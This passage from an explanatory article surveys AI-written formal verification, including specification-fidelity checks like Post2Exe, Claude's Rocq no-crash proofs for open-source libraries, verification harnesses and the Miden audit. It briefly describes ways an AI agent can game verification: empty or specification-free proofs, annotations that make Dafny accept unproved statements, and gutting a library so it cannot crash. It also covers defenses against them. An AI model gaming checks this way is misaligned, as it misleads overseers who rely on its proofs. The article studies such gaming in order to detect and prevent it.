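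Vempaty and colleagues noticed the problem in their own pipeline, VCG, which has separate agents for planning, specifications, code and proofs. By their rough count, 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted didn't refer to the specification. They added the check to the pipeline, so a component must now pass it to count as verified. They then translated the programs to Rust and ran tests that the agents hadn't seen.

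| Benchmark | Programs attempted | Fully verified | Verified but failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

A specification that misses part of the requirement is the most obvious possible cause of the failures, but the translation to Rust, the code that runs the tests, or the tests themselves could also have caused them. The researchers did not determine how many failures each one caused.

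### Testing the postcondition itself

Post2Exe turns a postcondition into a small function that accepts or rejects a result, then runs that function on right and wrong answers. This checks the postcondition, whereas hidden tests check the program. For example, if the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7, the rule "0 or more" accepts it but also accepts 0, so the rule is too weak. Lahiri's completeness score uses the same idea.

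Post2Exe comes from VeriContest, a benchmark by Xie and colleagues of 946 competitive-programming problems, for which a model must write Rust with a specification and a proof in Verus. Vempaty and colleagues ran Post2Exe on the 1,316 VCG programs for VeriContest that were fully verified and had passed the hidden tests. Of these, 535 (40.7%) passed Post2Exe and the benchmark's other checks, one of which compares the permitted inputs with the intended ones. So most of the programs apparently had specifications that didn't match the requirement, even though they had proofs and gave the right answers. The reason to believe those programs were right was the tests rather than the proof, and the proof might still succeed if an agent later edited the program and broke it.

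The 535 programs are 7.8% of all attempts. VeriContest reports 5.5% for GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, but those models didn't have the same opportunities to repair their work as VCG, so the figures don't show that VCG's method is better.

AxDafny, a system by Breen and colleagues, checks for other ways a proof can be empty. It flags missing postconditions, postconditions that are always true, and annotations that make Dafny accept a statement without proving it. A language model then reviews the program for other kinds of cheating. According to Vempaty and colleagues, AxDafny doesn't report whether the specifications match the requirements. They recommend publishing a measure of reference to the specification or of fidelity, preferably both, alongside any verification rate.

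None of these checks would establish whether the manager meant to count an order of exactly 1000. Post2Exe could reject a specification that counts one, but only if someone had supplied a test with the right total for that order.

### Proving that 123 libraries don't crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project of this kind, in which the company's security researchers and the verification firm Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from *fuzz harnesses* instead of writing specifications. These short programs feed random bytes to a library to see whether it crashes, and many open-source projects already maintain them for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service.

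Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project works:

1. A compiler combines the library and a harness into one program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. It adds checks that turn invalid memory access into a crash, which might otherwise go unnoticed.
2. A tool generates the theorem from the compiled program, so nobody writes it by hand. It states that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, whatever the operating system does within the project's model of Linux.
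3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a bug, it changes the library. The tool generates a new theorem for the changed program, and Claude proves that one.

An agent could make step 4 easy by changing the program so that it does nothing and therefore can't crash. To discourage this, the team penalised changes to the library, gave credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and audited every change.

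Claude's no-crash proofs covered 239 fuzz-test harnesses and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For comparison, Lim and colleagues put the effort to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel, at about twenty person-years. Claude's proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but people hardly need to read them because the proof assistant's kernel checks every step. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, some of which occur only on inputs of tens of megabytes that fuzzing is unlikely to try.

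These proofs are about the compiled code, so they hold even if the C compiler has bugs. They depend on the project's descriptions of RISC-V and Linux, and they cover only single-threaded programs. Compiling one of the libraries for an x86 processor produces a different program, which the proof doesn't cover.

A theorem that covers only crashes also has little to do with what a library is for, since a program that always ends normally with the wrong answer satisfies it. The manager's program would pass such a check with either `> 1000` or `>= 1000`, and it would also pass if it subtracted the refunds. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes the related point that when software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, the bug rarely causes a failure that automatic tools can detect.

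Many of the theorems rule out more than crashes, because their harnesses test for more. If a harness compresses data, decompresses it and stops with an error unless the result equals the original, then proving that it never fails proves that decompression restores the original data. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that Claude proved the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib against RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a separate project in which ten agents built their own version of zlib and proved it in Lean. Compression suits this work well because, unlike the manager's report, it has a written standard and an obvious test of success.

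### A correct proof and a remaining bug

Lim and colleagues argue that fuzz harnesses make poor specifications even for crashes, because each one uses a library in a single way. In their example, a small library reads data in chunks. Suppose it holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The first request returns bytes 0 to 39. The second should return the remaining 24, but the library limits each request to the total size instead of the remaining size, so it copies 40 bytes and reads 16 past the end of the data.

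The harness for this library opens the data, reads once and closes it. A proof that the harness never crashes is correct, but any program that reads twice can still trigger the bug. Calling the library's functions in random order wouldn't solve this, because most random orders break the library's rules, for instance by reading before opening, and the resulting crashes would be the caller's fault.

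Lim and colleagues therefore propose *verification harnesses*, which turn the input bytes into any permitted sequence of library calls. A proof about such a harness covers every program that uses the library properly. One agent infers the rules for proper use from the library's code and documentation, another expresses the rules about call order in temporal logic, and a third writes the harness. The researchers have published harnesses for 29 libraries and also checked these harnesses by hand. Proofs about them are harder because they must cover call sequences of any length, so the researchers offer the harnesses as open challenges.

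This moves part of the problem to the rules. If an agent concluded from the documentation that programs may read only once, the harness would never read twice, and the proof would miss the same bug. But an auditor could read the rule and ask the library's developers whether it is right.

### Specification as the bottleneck

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that when a model can write a 600,000-line proof, the hard part is deciding what to prove. They write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification and so benefits if customers believe this. They are responding to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 describe a software kit's code in formal languages, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say that finding them doesn't show that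 the rest of the code is correct.

A model's formal description of code may not match the code. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to describe how the etcd database keeps its copies consistent. Claude almost exactly reproduced the description in the appendix of the original paper on the method. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code. Fixed translation rules are safer because correcting a rule corrects every program that uses it. An easier precaution is to run the description and the program on the same inputs and compare the results.

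The other concern is that a theorem can be true but useless. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from another 2026 study, in which a model had to formalise a deliberately wrong step: if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51. The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45. The model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number gives 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. Similarly, if the manager's program had a `requires` line that no list of orders could satisfy, Dafny would accept any code below it.

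A specification can also be sound but omit something everyone wanted. This happened in the steel study without anyone planting an error. The audit tool proved three safety rules for all 174 programs, including one against making the slab too thin. Yet the best program got stuck in 5 of 42 scenarios that differed from those used to develop it. In one, the slab had 3.400015 mm left to remove and the mill allowed 3.4 mm per pass. Because of that tiny difference, the program skipped its finishing step and requested a 0.5 mm pass. The simulator ignores passes under 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same and the program kept repeating the request. None of the safety rules requires progress, so the stuck program could still obey them all. Siboni and colleagues say that one more rule, requiring a pass of at least 1 mm whenever one is needed and possible, would have caught this.

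People could have written that rule at the start if they had thought of it. PDD Kit's decision cards and TiCoder's questions are meant to prompt people to think of such rules earlier.

### Tools and proofs for a small language

A small language can make verification harder at first because nobody has built tools for it. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how Trail of Bits prepared to audit part of Miden, a virtual machine that produces cryptographic evidence that it ran a program correctly. Miden's core library is written in Miden's own assembly language, which the auditors had never seen. Instructions in this language take their inputs from a stack of values and put the results back on top. The code doesn't name these values, so a reader has to keep track of what is on the stack.

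The auditors had six months before the code was ready, and used the time to have AI agents build what was missing:

- An editor extension shows what each instruction does and how it changes the stack.
- A decompiler turns the assembly into more readable code with named variables. It covers only part of the language, because the auditors preferred no translation to a wrong one.
- A static analyser searches the code for suspicious patterns.
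- A model of the virtual machine in Lean makes it possible to prove what library procedures do.

Claude planned and wrote the decompiler, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed the code. After each new feature, agents compared randomly chosen procedures with their decompiled versions, and any errors became permanent tests.

The tools found real security flaws. In one, the library used an unchecked value supplied by whoever runs the program, so an attacker could have forged signatures and stolen money from account holders. Using the Lean model, the agents also produced 95 machine-checked proofs that procedures in the core library are correct. Those proofs are about the model, so they apply to Miden only as far as the model matches the real machine.

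The audit weakens one objection to small languages, that they lack the tools Python programmers take for granted, because agents can now build such tools in months. But these tools are also generated code, and a decompiler that mistranslates a procedure would mislead the people who rely on it to understand the code.

### What a proof adds to an explanation

If a verifier proves that the manager's program returns the sum of each region's sales over 1000, the auditor knows that it does so for every list of orders, including untested ones. The auditor doesn't have to read the loop or trust the model that wrote it. No summary or session log gives as much assurance about what a program does.

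The proof doesn't show why the specification uses 1000. Either someone approved that number or a model guessed it, and the proof is the same in both cases. It also doesn't show why the program uses a dictionary, or why it goes through the orders once instead of once per region, because many different programs satisfy the same specification.

A verifier can help explain why a line of code is there by linking it to a line of the specification. If the auditor deletes the test for `"sale"` and runs the verifier again, the proof fails, and a counterexample might show a refund being added to North's total. The auditor can conclude that the program needs the test to satisfy the rule about sales. If the proof still succeeds after a line is deleted, the auditor learns only that the stated rules don't require that line. It might be left over from an earlier draft, or it might serve a purpose that nobody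 wrote down.

In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) attributes some of the new interest in verification to people not fully understanding the programs that AI agents write for them. A proof makes this lack of understanding less dangerous but doesn't remedy it. Anyone who has to change the program later will still need to find out how it works.
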